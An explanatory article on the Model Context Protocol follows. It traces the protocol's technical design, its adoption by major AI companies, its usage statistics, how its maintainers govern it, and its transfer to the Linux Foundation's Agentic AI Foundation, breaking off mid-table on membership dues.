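# Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and its transfer to the Agentic AI Foundation

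## What MCP does, how Anthropic launched it and how competitors adopted it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open specification for how AI applications exchange messages with outside tools and data sources. An application that follows it can use a program somebody else wrote to search a company's files, query a database or send an email. Two engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed MCP in 2024, and the company published it on 25 November. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI products, announced support between March and May 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the Linux kernel and many other shared software projects.

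### The integration problem

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. For it to look something up in a customer database or change a calendar entry, the application around it needs code that connects it to that system. Before MCP, developers usually wrote new code for each pairing of application and system. AI companies offered their own mechanisms, such as plugins and OpenAI's function calling (a way for a model to request that the application run a named piece of code), but these were incompatible with one another. *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, a history of the protocol by the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company GitHub, gives the example of five AI applications and ten internal systems. Connecting every application to every system takes fifty integrations, each with its own login procedure and ways of failing.

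With a shared protocol, each application and each system implements the protocol once, which makes fifteen implementations. David Soria Parra, one of the two creators of MCP, says in the 2026 interview *Fireside Chat* that N applications and M systems need N×M integrations without a protocol and N+M+1 with one. The extra 1 is the protocol itself, which somebody has to design and maintain.

The saving grows as more applications and systems are connected. An eleventh system would require five more integrations without MCP and one with it. For one application and one system, MCP takes three pieces of work instead of one, and the two arrangements break even at two applications and three systems. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) acknowledges that a direct connection works fine for a single agent (an AI program that carries out a task in several steps)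 talking to a single service.

The formula also wrongly treats all fifteen implementations as equal. In the podcast *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (Soria Parra and Li, 2025), Soria Parra told the investor Yoko Li that the designers deliberately put the difficult parts on the application's side because they expected far fewer applications than systems. That keeps the work small for the owner of a database or an online service, but it also meant that applications implemented the specification unevenly. He told Li he regretted that most applications concentrated on tool calls and left out other features. A connector that relied on those features would not work everywhere, so "write it once" held best for plain tool calls.

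### How a client and a server work together

An MCP client is the part of an AI application that makes requests, and an MCP server is the program that offers the application tools or data. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, an application runs a separate client for each server it connects to.

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes tools as actions the model can take and resources as context it can pull in. For example, a tool might run a search, and a resource might be a file or a database record. Prompts are ready-made instructions with blanks to fill in, such as a template for reviewing code. Atlas survey's *MCP Protocol Fundamentals* (2026), a technical digest, sorts the three by who controls them: the model decides when to call a tool, the application decides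 which resources to load, and the user picks a prompt.

Suppose a user asks an AI application about otters, and the application has a connection to a server with a search tool. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns its list of tools, each with a unique name, a description in ordinary language and a formal statement of the inputs it takes.
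2. The application gives the model those descriptions along with the user's question. The model selects the tool called "search" and fills in the input, "otters".
3. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and that input.
4. The server runs the search and returns the result. The client passes it to the model, which writes an answer or selects another tool.

This order follows the message diagram in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, and the otter search is the sample request in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes of July 2026. The model reaches the server only through the client, so the application can ask the user for permission or refuse the request. If the server needs more input before it can finish, such as confirmation that the user wants to delete a record, it returns a request for that input, and the client repeats the call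 with the answer attached.

Until the summer of 2026, a client and server also had to open each connection with a handshake to exchange the versions and features they supported. The fifth release of the specification removed this step, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Each request now includes the client's details, and a client can send a discovery request beforehand to check a server's abilities.

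In step 2, every tool description takes up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work from at once. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) reports on an April 2026 developers' conference where Soria Parra described the effect on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. MCP tools had filled 22% of a context of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) before the application learned to look up tools only as it needed them. Afterwards they took up almost nothing. He blamed applications that load every tool at once, and the size of the improvement supports him, since only the application had changed.

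An MCP server can be local, running on the user's own computer, or remote, running elsewhere and reached over the internet. The Model Context Protocol documentation includes an example of each. The filesystem server, which lets Claude Desktop access a user's files, runs locally. The server of Sentry, a company whose software tracks errors in other programs, runs remotely on Sentry's platform. A local server suits one person working at one computer, but a company that wants its product to be reachable from every AI application, including those on phones and the web, needs a remote server.

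### The launch in November 2024

Soria Parra joined Anthropic in about the spring of 2024 to help its staff use Claude more. He told Li that he was frustrated because he could not build every colleague's workflow for them, and because he kept copying text between Claude Desktop and his code editor, Zed. He said Claude Desktop could visualise things but could not reach anything outside its text box, while Zed had his code but could not visualise it well. According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), he took the idea of a protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, that summer, and the two spent the next few months building it. Spahr-Summers wrote the first client into Claude Desktop, and Soria Parra wrote one into Zed. One of their first servers controlled a Chrome browser, which they chose partly because it made an impressive demonstration.

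On 25 November 2024 Anthropic released the result. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* lists three components:

- the specification, together with software development kits (SDKs), which are code libraries that implement the protocol in a particular programming language;
- support for local servers in Claude Desktop;
- a public collection of sample servers, for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database among others.

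MCP was at an early stage when it launched. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a preview the week before, counted thirteen sample servers and two SDK languages, TypeScript and Python, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Users could try the protocol only in Claude Desktop, with servers on the same computer, and had to edit a configuration file by hand to switch a server on. Remote servers with a standard login procedure followed in March 2025.

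Anthropic named six companies at launch. Block, a payments company, and Apollo, which runs a sales platform, had already integrated MCP into their systems. Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph, which make tools for programmers, were "working with" it. Zed and Sourcegraph also had their own announcements ready by that day, Sourcegraph's for its coding assistant, Cody. None of the six competed with Anthropic in developing leading general-purpose models.

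Anthropic released MCP under an open-source licence, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) reported that day. Such a licence lets anyone use, copy and change a work and build products on it, so competitors could implement MCP from the first day without signing a contract or paying a fee. Soria Parra thinks a protocol could not work otherwise, because strangers have to be free to write both the clients and the servers.

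### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI adopted MCP four months after the launch. On 26 March 2025 the company's developer account announced, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that MCP servers now worked with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote the same day that "people love MCP and we are excited to add support across our products". The ChatGPT desktop application and the Responses API, through which developers' programs use OpenAI's models, were to get support over the following months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025).

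Google followed two weeks later. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" that was "rapidly becoming an open standard for the AI agentic era", and promised support in the Gemini models and their SDK. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* carries his post beside Altman's. *Google Teams Up with Anthropic to Make AI Smarter and More Connected* (Chaudhary, 2025) dates the announcement to Wednesday 9 April 2025. Support arrived in May, when Google (2025) told developers at its I/O conference that the Gemini API and SDK were compatible with MCP tools. Google had its own protocol by then, Agent2Agent, but said it did a different job, letting agents talk to each other while MCP let them reach other services.

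Microsoft had already released Playwright-MCP, an MCP server for controlling a web browser, that spring, as Cloud Wars reported. It committed to MCP more broadly at its Build conference on 19 May 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced support in Azure AI Foundry, its service for building agents, and CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025) also lists GitHub, Copilot Studio, Dynamics 365, the Semantic Kernel toolkit and Windows 11. Support was immediate except in Windows, where developers would get an early preview "in the coming months". Microsoft and GitHub joined the protocol's steering committee that day, according to Xinhua's *GitHub, Microsoft join Anthropic's MCP steering committee* (2025), and Microsoft contributed an updated authorisation specification, which MobileSyrup describes as letting people use their existing trusted sign-in methods. This work on the protocol itself went further than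 OpenAI's and Google's first announcements, which concerned their own products, although Hassabis had also said he looked forward to developing MCP with its team.

A product could be listed as an adopter long before it fully supported MCP. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, from December 2025, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code as adopters. Yet in September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) described OpenAI as still bringing full support to ChatGPT, including tools that take actions. Google also added support on the other side of the connection, extending MCP to its own services on 10 December 2025 (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*).

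### What the usage figures measure

The most common figure for MCP's growth is the number of times that developers' computers download its SDKs in a month.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 90 million a month | Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby SDKs | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |
| December 2025 | over 97 million a month | Python and TypeScript SDKs | Anthropic |
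| December 2025 | over 10,000 | active public servers | Anthropic |
| Early April 2026 | over 110 million a month | SDK downloads | Agentic AI Foundation |
| 22 April 2026 | over 300 million a month | SDK downloads | Anthropic |
| 28 July 2026 | over 400 million a month | SDK downloads | Anthropic |
| 28 July 2026 | close to 500 million a month | the main ("Tier 1") SDKs | Model Context Protocol |
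| 23 November 2026 | over 700 million in 30 days | Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby SDKs | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |

The two figures for April 2026 are hard to reconcile, since downloads are very unlikely to have almost tripled in three weeks. The lower one comes from Soria Parra's conference talk and may have been out of date when he gave it. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put the total for the protocol's second year at more than 4.5 billion, an average of about 375 million a month, which fits the higher figure better. Either way, downloads rose more than sevenfold between November 2025 and November 2026.

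Download counts do not measure how many people use MCP. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain, another popular toolkit for building AI applications, both list the MCP library as a dependency, meaning a component they need in order to run. Anyone who installs either of them downloads MCP automatically, even if they never connect to a server. Automated software tests often reinstall every library on each run, so one team can account for thousands of downloads. The counts can also understate use, because a company may download an SDK once, build a remote server with it and serve a million customers.

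Counts of servers have a similar weakness. On 5 December 2026 AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* had 78,140 listings, nearly all from the official public registry. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 10,000 of a year before, because Anthropic counted active servers and the registry lists whatever developers submit. AgentMarketIndex could find an install count for only 24,806 listings, and ten listings made up about 65% of the installs it measured. Public lists also leave out the servers that companies run privately, which Soria Parra considers the most important part of MCP's use. Uber's engineers, for example, told the April conference that they had built a system to turn the company's more than 10,000 internal services into MCP tools, and that its agents ran over 60,000 times a week.

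Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use, because each is a request that an application sent. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that ChatGPT users' MCP calls more than doubled in August 2026, reaching 98 times their January level. It gave no absolute number, and a single question to ChatGPT can trigger several calls, so the multiple overstates the growth in users by an unknown amount. OpenAI was also widening access to MCP inside ChatGPT during those months. The closest figure to a count of people is Anthropic's April 2026 statement that "millions" use MCP with Claude every day.

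### Open licence and de facto standard

A de facto standard is a specification that most of an industry follows although no official standards body has adopted it. Anthropic called MCP a "standard" in its launch announcement, but only two companies had integrated it by then, so the word described an ambition. Anthropic could grant MCP's open licence alone, and did so at launch. Becoming a de facto standard depended on other companies adopting MCP, which took months.

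It is hard to say exactly when MCP became the de facto standard. Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025) raised the possibility in its headline on 10 April 2025. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), published on the protocol's first anniversary that November, said MCP had become the standard, but it came from the protocol's maintainers, who were not neutral. Competitors' adoption is better evidence, and it suggests late May 2025. By then OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each had at least one product that worked with MCP, and Willison (2025), in *LLM digest*, noted that three big companies had added support within eight days of one another that month.

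The licence made adoption easier because those companies did not have to negotiate with Anthropic, a rival. It did not require anyone to adopt MCP or keep using it, and it did not give OpenAI or Google a vote on the next version of the specification.

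## Who decides what the MCP specification says

Eight people, the Core Maintainers, vote on MCP's next version. Two of them, both Anthropic employees, are also Lead Maintainers, who can veto anything the group decides. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon each employ one of the other six. The rules that grant these powers date from 31 July 2025, when MCP was eight months old and already on its third version.

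| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release |
| 2025-03-26 | Standard authorisation for remote servers; a new way to carry messages over the web |
| 2025-06-18 | Authorisation revised; servers can ask the user for more information during a call |
| 2025-11-25 | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| 2026-07-28 | Handshake and sessions removed; a policy for retiring features |
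| 2027-03-30 | Planned |

### Informal decisions before July 2025

In MCP's first months, contributors proposed changes through pull requests on GitHub, which are edits that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The project had no published rules for who would decide or how. The spring 2025 revision of MCP's authorisation rules went through this informal process.

Version 2025-03-26 relied on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to an account on another without handing over the password. OAuth separates two jobs. An authorisation server checks who the user is and issues an access token, which works like a temporary key. A resource server holds the data and checks the token. The March text and diagrams showed the MCP server doing both jobs. On 3 April, the OAuth specialist Parecki (2025) objected in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that the MCP server did not need to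 do both. A company that followed the diagrams would have built a login system into its MCP servers even if it already ran an identity system for its staff.

Four days later Den Delimarsky, then an engineer at Microsoft, opened a pull request titled *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*. He proposed, posting as localden (2025), that an MCP server act only as a resource server and leave logins to an outside identity provider. The pull request grew to 112 commits, or saved sets of edits, but the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June cites a different pull request, number 338, for the change.

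Version 2025-06-18 adopted the separation. According to Parecki (2025), MCP servers no longer issue tokens or check users' identities, and a client can find out from the MCP server which authorisation server to use. The new version also required clients to name the server they want a token for. Otherwise, a malicious server could obtain a token from a client and try it on another service. The Latent Space podcast about MCP's first year describes the March version as not ready for enterprises and the June version as the fix.

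The informal process had therefore repaired a serious flaw in twelve weeks, with help from an outside critic and a competitor's engineer. Its weakness was that people outside the project could not see how the maintainers reached a decision, or what to do if they disagreed with it.

### The powers of the maintainers

David Soria Parra made that complaint himself on 8 July 2025 in *Model Context Protocol Governance* (proposal SEP-932). He wrote that contributors had no clear view of decisions and no defined way to influence them, and that the project had no formal way to settle disputes. He warned that the ecosystem could fragment and that people would lose trust in it.

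The Model Context Protocol announcement of 31 July introduced written proposals, three ranks of maintainer and a meeting every two weeks with public notes. It described the project's existing power structure more than it changed it. In SEP-932, Soria Parra called the hierarchy "effectively how the project decisions are made today". The proposal named him and his co-creator, Justin Spahr-Summers, as Lead Maintainers.

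The current Model Context Protocol governance page divides the powers like this:

- Maintainers each look after an area, such as an SDK or the documentation, and make the decisions within it.
- Core Maintainers steer the specification and vote on proposals. They appoint and remove Maintainers, and can veto a Maintainer's decision by majority vote.
- Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by Maintainers or Core Maintainers. They also appoint and remove Core Maintainers.

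The project calls a Lead Maintainer a "benevolent dictator for life", a common joke title in open-source software. Lead Maintainers do hold the role for life, according to the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, which defines each rank. Core Maintainers can nominate a new Core Maintainer by majority, but the Lead Maintainers have to approve the choice and can also appoint someone directly. The project expects Lead Maintainers to explain their reasoning in public and to step in only when a governance decision is contested or the Core Maintainers cannot agree. However, the rules give the Core Maintainers no way to override a Lead Maintainer's veto.

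Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules. The proposal must include a rationale and the exact wording, and it must be open for comment for at least five days before a recorded vote. The amendment then needs votes from two-thirds of all Core Maintainers and approval from LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company that houses the project.

These terms come from SEP-2085, *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, which Soria Parra wrote in December 2025. Soria Parra (2025) considered letting any maintainer propose amendments but decided it could make the governance unstable. He also rejected a thirty-day comment period as excessive, arguing that five days covers at least one meeting cycle. That argument is wrong because the Core Maintainers meet every two weeks, so an amendment could be open for comment and go to a vote on Discord, the project's chat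 server, between two meetings.

SEP-2085 also covers succession. When a Lead Maintainer leaves, any remaining Lead Maintainers choose the replacement, and the other Core Maintainers get no vote. If no Lead Maintainers remain, the Core Maintainers have thirty days to appoint one by majority vote, and project decisions require a two-thirds vote until they do. Soria Parra rejected an open election as slow and potentially disruptive.

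### Who holds the eight votes

The two Lead Maintainers belong to the Core Maintainer group, so it has eight votes.

| Member | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Unconfirmed |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI |
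| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | Amazon Web Services |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Microsoft |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Google Cloud |

The governance page lists names without employers. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) names the employers of Alexander, McCaffrey and Van Gent, and the April 2026 Model Context Protocol announcement names those of Delimarsky and Liguori.

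An amendment needs two-thirds of the eight votes, which means six. Anthropic's staff have three, or four if Carleton works there too, so they would need two or three more from other companies to pass one. They can block an amendment with just three votes, because that leaves at most five in favour. They hardly need to, since an amendment that both Lead Maintainers dislike will never be proposed.

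The two-thirds rule restrains the Lead Maintainers less than this arithmetic suggests, because they also choose the voters. If Anthropic's staff have four of the eight votes and the Lead Maintainers removed two other members, Anthropic's staff would have four of six votes, exactly two-thirds. LF Projects would still have to approve the result. However, of the four Core Maintainers the Lead Maintainers added between January and April 2026, three work for Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

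No company owns a seat. Soria Parra gave three reasons in SEP-932: decisions should be based on the protocol's interests rather than companies', no single organisation should be able to take control of the project, and work should continue when people change jobs.

Delimarsky's career shows that these aims can conflict. He worked in Microsoft's CoreAI division before he joined Anthropic. Because roles belong to individuals, he kept his standing in the project when he changed employer, and MCP kept someone who had co-written its authorisation rules and led the November 2025 release. In April 2026 he rose from Core Maintainer to Lead Maintainer alongside Soria Parra, and from then on both people with a veto were Anthropic employees. The rule gave the project continuity, but it does not guard against capture, because a company can gain a seat by hiring the person who holds it, and there is no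 limit on how many seats one company's staff may hold.

A limit on maintainers per employer would address that directly, but it could force out maintainers who change jobs. The project has chosen softer safeguards. Core Maintainers are supposed to consider whether their group reflects the breadth of MCP's users when they assess candidates. A Core Maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not share an employer with either side.

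### How a proposal becomes part of the specification

Anyone who wants to add, change or remove a protocol feature has to write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* exempt bug fixes and clarifications. The guidelines offer SEP-2567, which removed sessions from the protocol, as a worked example. Alexander wrote it, and it carries the date 11 March 2026. A SEP goes through four stages:

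1. It needs a sponsor, who manages its progress. Alexander sponsored his own proposal. Under rules from the autumn of 2026, a working group (a team of contributors responsible for one area) has to sponsor a SEP, or in exceptional cases the Core Maintainers as a body. If no sponsor comes forward within 180 days, the Core Maintainers close the proposal, though its author can revive it later.
2. While it is a draft, other contributors comment on it and the author shows that it works in a prototype. Nearly all of MCP's official SDKs could already run without sessions when Alexander wrote his; the exception was the one for PHP.
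3. The sponsor puts it on the agenda of the Core Maintainers' meeting. They accept it, reject it or send it back with comments. The governance page does not set a number of votes for acceptance.
4. The author of an accepted SEP writes the text for the specification and finishes a working implementation. If the change affects how software behaves, somebody also has to write a test that checks for it. The sponsor then marks the SEP as Final.

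All of this happens in one pull request, whose number becomes the SEP's number. Until November 2025, authors posted SEPs as GitHub issues, which are discussion threads. The Model Context Protocol (2025) notice of the change explains that using issues split the debate between two places and left no record of how a proposal's text had changed.

### Why the maintainers removed sessions

Under the earlier versions, a server could give each client a session ID at the start of a connection, and the client repeated it with every request. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the opening handshake was compulsory but session IDs were optional for the server. A busy service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. With sessions, either the load balancer had to send each client back to the copy that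 held its session data, or all the copies had to share a store of that data.

The proposal *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), sponsored by Van Gent, removed the handshake. Its draft originally included commands for creating and deleting sessions. The Core Maintainers decided that MCP should have no sessions at all, and *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) is the proposal to remove them.

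Alexander's main argument was that server developers could not know what a session meant. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, and web applications typically opened one per page load. If a shop's server tied a shopping basket to the session, it would lose the basket between two calls from ChatGPT, and with a desktop application it might mix the contents of separate conversations.

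Sessions also caused unnecessary traffic. A server could show different tools in different sessions, so a client had to request the list again in each new session. If an agent starts 20 helper agents and each connects to 5 servers, they make 100 requests for tool lists. Without sessions, the first agent can fetch 5 lists and share them. Making sessions optional would not have helped, because the client could not know in advance which servers used them.

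In the new version, the shop's server offers a tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. Alexander answered the objection that a model might garble or lose the identifier by saying that current models already carry file paths and web addresses reliably. He was more careful about security, and recommended that servers check on every call whether the user has permission to use the basket, because identifiers will end up in chat logs where other people may see them.

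Alexander reported an automated survey of how much the change would break, based on 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. Of these, 90% did not use session IDs in their own code and another 6% or so contained only standard set-up code, leaving just under 4% that needed real changes. A language model classified the servers, and the sample could not include companies' private internal servers. McCaffrey's figure for Microsoft's servers was less favourable. She told the software company Arcade that about 90% of use cases did without the features that sessions supported, so about 10% may have relied on them. She also said that 40 to 50% of the protocol messages on Microsoft's servers were pure overhead.

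Several companies pushed for this change. Van Gent and Shaun Smith, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, led the working group responsible for it. *Stateless*, the Agentic AI Foundation's account of Van Gent and Smith's April 2026 talk, says Smith's team reported that a single tool call could generate more than 100 protocol messages. An Anthropic employee wrote the decisive proposal, but engineers at Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face had their own reasons to want it.

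Alexander's proposal removed sessions without a transition period. The same release introduced a policy that normally guarantees at least twelve months between deciding to retire a feature and removing it, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog applies it to several other features, including log messages. Servers that depended on sessions could stay on the old version until they were ready. The maintainers said in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement that the rework "needed a clean break" and that they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm. They froze the text on 21 May, which gave developers ten weeks to test it.

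### The roadmap and the release cycle

In the Model Context Protocol roadmap of March 2026, the Core Maintainers called their full review of every SEP a bottleneck and planned to let trusted working groups accept proposals in their own areas. Under the current rules, working groups sponsor SEPs and their leads can close unsuitable ones, subject to appeal, but the Core Maintainers still decide on every SEP that reaches formal review.

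They also influence which proposals get that far. On 22 August 2026 Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, announced five priorities:

- messaging for agents that work for a long time
- a single way of carrying messages for local and remote servers
- identity and security for agents
- better handling of tools and their results
- easier SDKs

The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap lists the Core Maintainers responsible for each priority. Van Gent of Google and Cooper of OpenAI handle message transport, and the two Lead Maintainers handle the SDKs. Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) on these priorities get faster review, while others wait longer and must meet a higher bar.

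Releases had been irregular, with the gap between versions growing from twelve weeks in spring 2025 to eight months before July 2026. Van Gent and Smith had expected the July release in June. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), published on 11 November, set a regular schedule, which Van Gent had written up as SEP-3398. New versions will generally appear on the last Tuesday of March and September. A proposal that is not ready will wait for a later version instead of delaying the release. In the final month before a release, only critical fixes can go in, and each needs a full vote of the Core Maintainers.

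The maintainers have moved the planned release of the next version from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, eight months after the last one. Authors have until mid-January to finish proposals for it.

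## What Anthropic donated and what the Agentic AI Foundation controls

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP, moving its legal home to the Linux Foundation but leaving the same people in charge of its specification. The Linux Foundation announced the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) the same day. The AAIF controls a shared budget and decides which other projects may join, but it has no vote on the protocol.

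Anthropic, OpenAI and Block co-founded the AAIF. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the financial data company Bloomberg backed it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement (2025), all eight joined at the highest membership tier, Platinum.

### The three founding projects

Each co-founder contributed one project: Anthropic gave MCP, OpenAI gave AGENTS.md and Block gave goose.

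AGENTS.md is a convention for a text file that tells AI coding agents how to work on a software project. OpenAI (2025) created it to give Codex, its coding agent, a predictable place to find a project's coding conventions, build steps and testing requirements. The file sits beside README.md, which introduces the project to human readers. Because many agents follow the convention, a team can write one set of instructions for all of them. OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025 and said in December that more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it. On the same day as OpenAI's December statement, Block (2025) put the number at more than 20,000 projects, probably from an older count.

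AGENTS.md works without MCP, since it involves no client, server or messages, but an agent can use both. It might read in AGENTS.md that it must run the tests before submitting a change, then submit the change through an MCP server.

Goose is an open-source agent that runs mainly on the user's own computer. It depends directly on MCP because it reaches its tools through a built-in MCP client. Block released Goose in early 2025 and calls it a reference implementation of MCP, meaning working software that shows other developers how to apply the protocol. Block's engineers had contributed to MCP since the protocol's first release, and several sat on its steering committee.

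A smaller member, Obot.ai, donated the MCP Dev Summit at the launch. The AAIF therefore also took over the protocol's developer conference.

### What moved and what stayed

| Matter | Who controls it now | Did the donation change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the specification | MCP's maintainers | No |
| MCP's governance rules | MCP's maintainers, with approval from LF Projects | Yes, it added the approval |
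| Rules for using the MCP name | LF Projects | Yes |
| Shared budget, new members and new projects | AAIF Governing Board | Yes, these powers are new |

The maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that "for MCP little changes". They kept their roles and their process for deciding on proposals, and the Linux Foundation committed not to dictate the protocol's technical direction. Anthropic promised to keep investing in MCP and maintaining its core infrastructure.

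David Nalley, who chairs the board, described its role more broadly in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), writing that it would begin setting "the governance structure for the projects under its care". MCP's own rules give the board no such power, and the board has no part in amending them. It could still affect MCP indirectly through what it chooses to fund.

Nalley also credited the move with making it possible for Anthropic and OpenAI to develop MCP Apps together. This extension, released on 26 January 2026, lets a tool return something interactive, such as a form or a dashboard, inside a conversation. It builds on OpenAI's Apps SDK and a community project called MCP-UI. However, OpenAI said on the day of the donation that it had announced this collaboration the week before. The companies were presumably already planning the AAIF by then, which may have helped, but they did not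 need to wait for the transfer to work together.

### The legal form and the licence

MCP's formal name is now "Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC". LF Projects is a Delaware company that houses many Linux Foundation projects. Each series is a separate part of the company that can hold its own assets and debts. MCP therefore deals with two separate Linux Foundation bodies: LF Projects, its legal home, and the AAIF, which raises and spends money.

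Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance rules, contributors keep the copyright in their new contributions, so LF Projects does not own the copyright in everything written for MCP. Contributors license their code and specification text under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence. Other documentation uses a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source. The Core Maintainers can approve a different open licence as an exception.

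MCP's earlier code was under the MIT licence, a shorter open-source licence that differs from Apache 2.0 mainly in that it doesn't mention patents. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor expressly licenses any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. That protection is useful when companies with large patent portfolios write a protocol together and their competitors build products on it.

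The project could not change the old code's licence without its authors' consent. The programmer koic reported in *MCPがApache 2.0へのライセンス移行を開始した*, the month after the donation, that contributions whose authors have agreed are under Apache 2.0 and the rest can remain under MIT. Debian, which distributes a free operating system, lists both licences for MCP's Ruby SDK because the individual files don't show which one applies. Developers can use the code either way, but Apache 2.0's express patent licence may not cover all of it.

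Debian's entry also lists "Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC" as the copyright holder for 2024 and 2025. This seems to conflict with the rule that contributors keep their copyright. The entry is probably a collective notice, and it isn't evidence that contributors signed over their rights.

### The MCP name

An open licence lets anyone copy the MCP specification, alter it and publish the result, but the trademark owner can object if they call it MCP. Since the donation, people who use the name have had to follow LF Projects' trademark guidelines.

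Transferring the registrations has taken longer. Anthropic applied to register "Model Context Protocol" in the United States on 6 February 2025. The directory entry *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL Trademark* dates the registration to 11 November 2025, four weeks before the donation. In February 2026, the entry still listed Anthropic as the owner.

Anthropic applied for a second mark on the same day. The directory entry *MPC Trademark* spells it "MPC", probably a typo for MCP. By June 2026 that entry listed LF Projects alongside Anthropic under the owner's details, which suggests that Anthropic had transferred the mark or was transferring it. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL* record still listed Anthropic as the applicant that month.

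Anthropic had not finished transferring the name half a year after it announced the donation, and it is unclear whether the full US registration has since followed. The delay may be ordinary paperwork, because companies have to record a trademark transfer separately in each country.

### The Governing Board and the Technical Committee

The AAIF is a directed fund, which means that member companies pay dues and a board decides how to spend them. The board also recruits members and approves new projects. The Linux Foundation runs other directed funds, including the Confidential Computing Consortium, whose purpose under its participation agreement (2024) is to "raise, budget and spend funds" in support of technical projects.

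Each Platinum member has a guaranteed seat on the board, and the Gold members elect someone to a shared seat. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page had eight people in July 2026:

| Board member | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| David Nalley | AWS | Chair |
| April Kyle Nassi | Google | Treasurer |
| Nick Cooper | OpenAI | Member |
| Chris DiBona | Microsoft | Member |
| Brendan Irvine-Broque | Cloudflare | Member |
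| Linzy McCartney | Anthropic | Member |
| Ania Musial | Bloomberg | Member |
| Zhong Wu | Shopify | Gold representative |

Nalley, a former president of the Apache Software Foundation, became chair in February 2026. McCartney is an intellectual property lawyer. Cooper, who represents OpenAI, is the only board member who is also an MCP Core Maintainer, and so votes on both the fund's budget and the protocol's text.

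Block is the only Platinum member without a representative on that list, but it does not appear to have left the AAIF. Goose's creator held Block's seat on the Technical Committee in July, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) included the company among the AAIF's key backers in August. In October, the AAIF still described all eight Platinum places as taken. Block's board seat therefore looks vacant. Manik Surtani, Block's head of open source at the launch, has since become the AAIF's chief technology officer, which would explain the vacancy if he had been Block's representative.

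The Technical Committee has one representative from each Platinum member and none from the other tiers. It sets the requirements for new projects and reviews project proposals, but it does not review changes to MCP. The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch. Anthropic chairs the committee and Microsoft co-chairs it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's membership list from July 2026. Google Cloud identifies the chair as David Soria Parra, who is also one of MCP's two Lead Maintainers.

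The board has also set up seven working groups, on subjects such as identity, security, commerce and regulation. They draft proposals for the board and the Technical Committee, and members from every tier can take part. These groups are separate from MCP's own working groups.

### What membership costs

| Tier | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Dues for others | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
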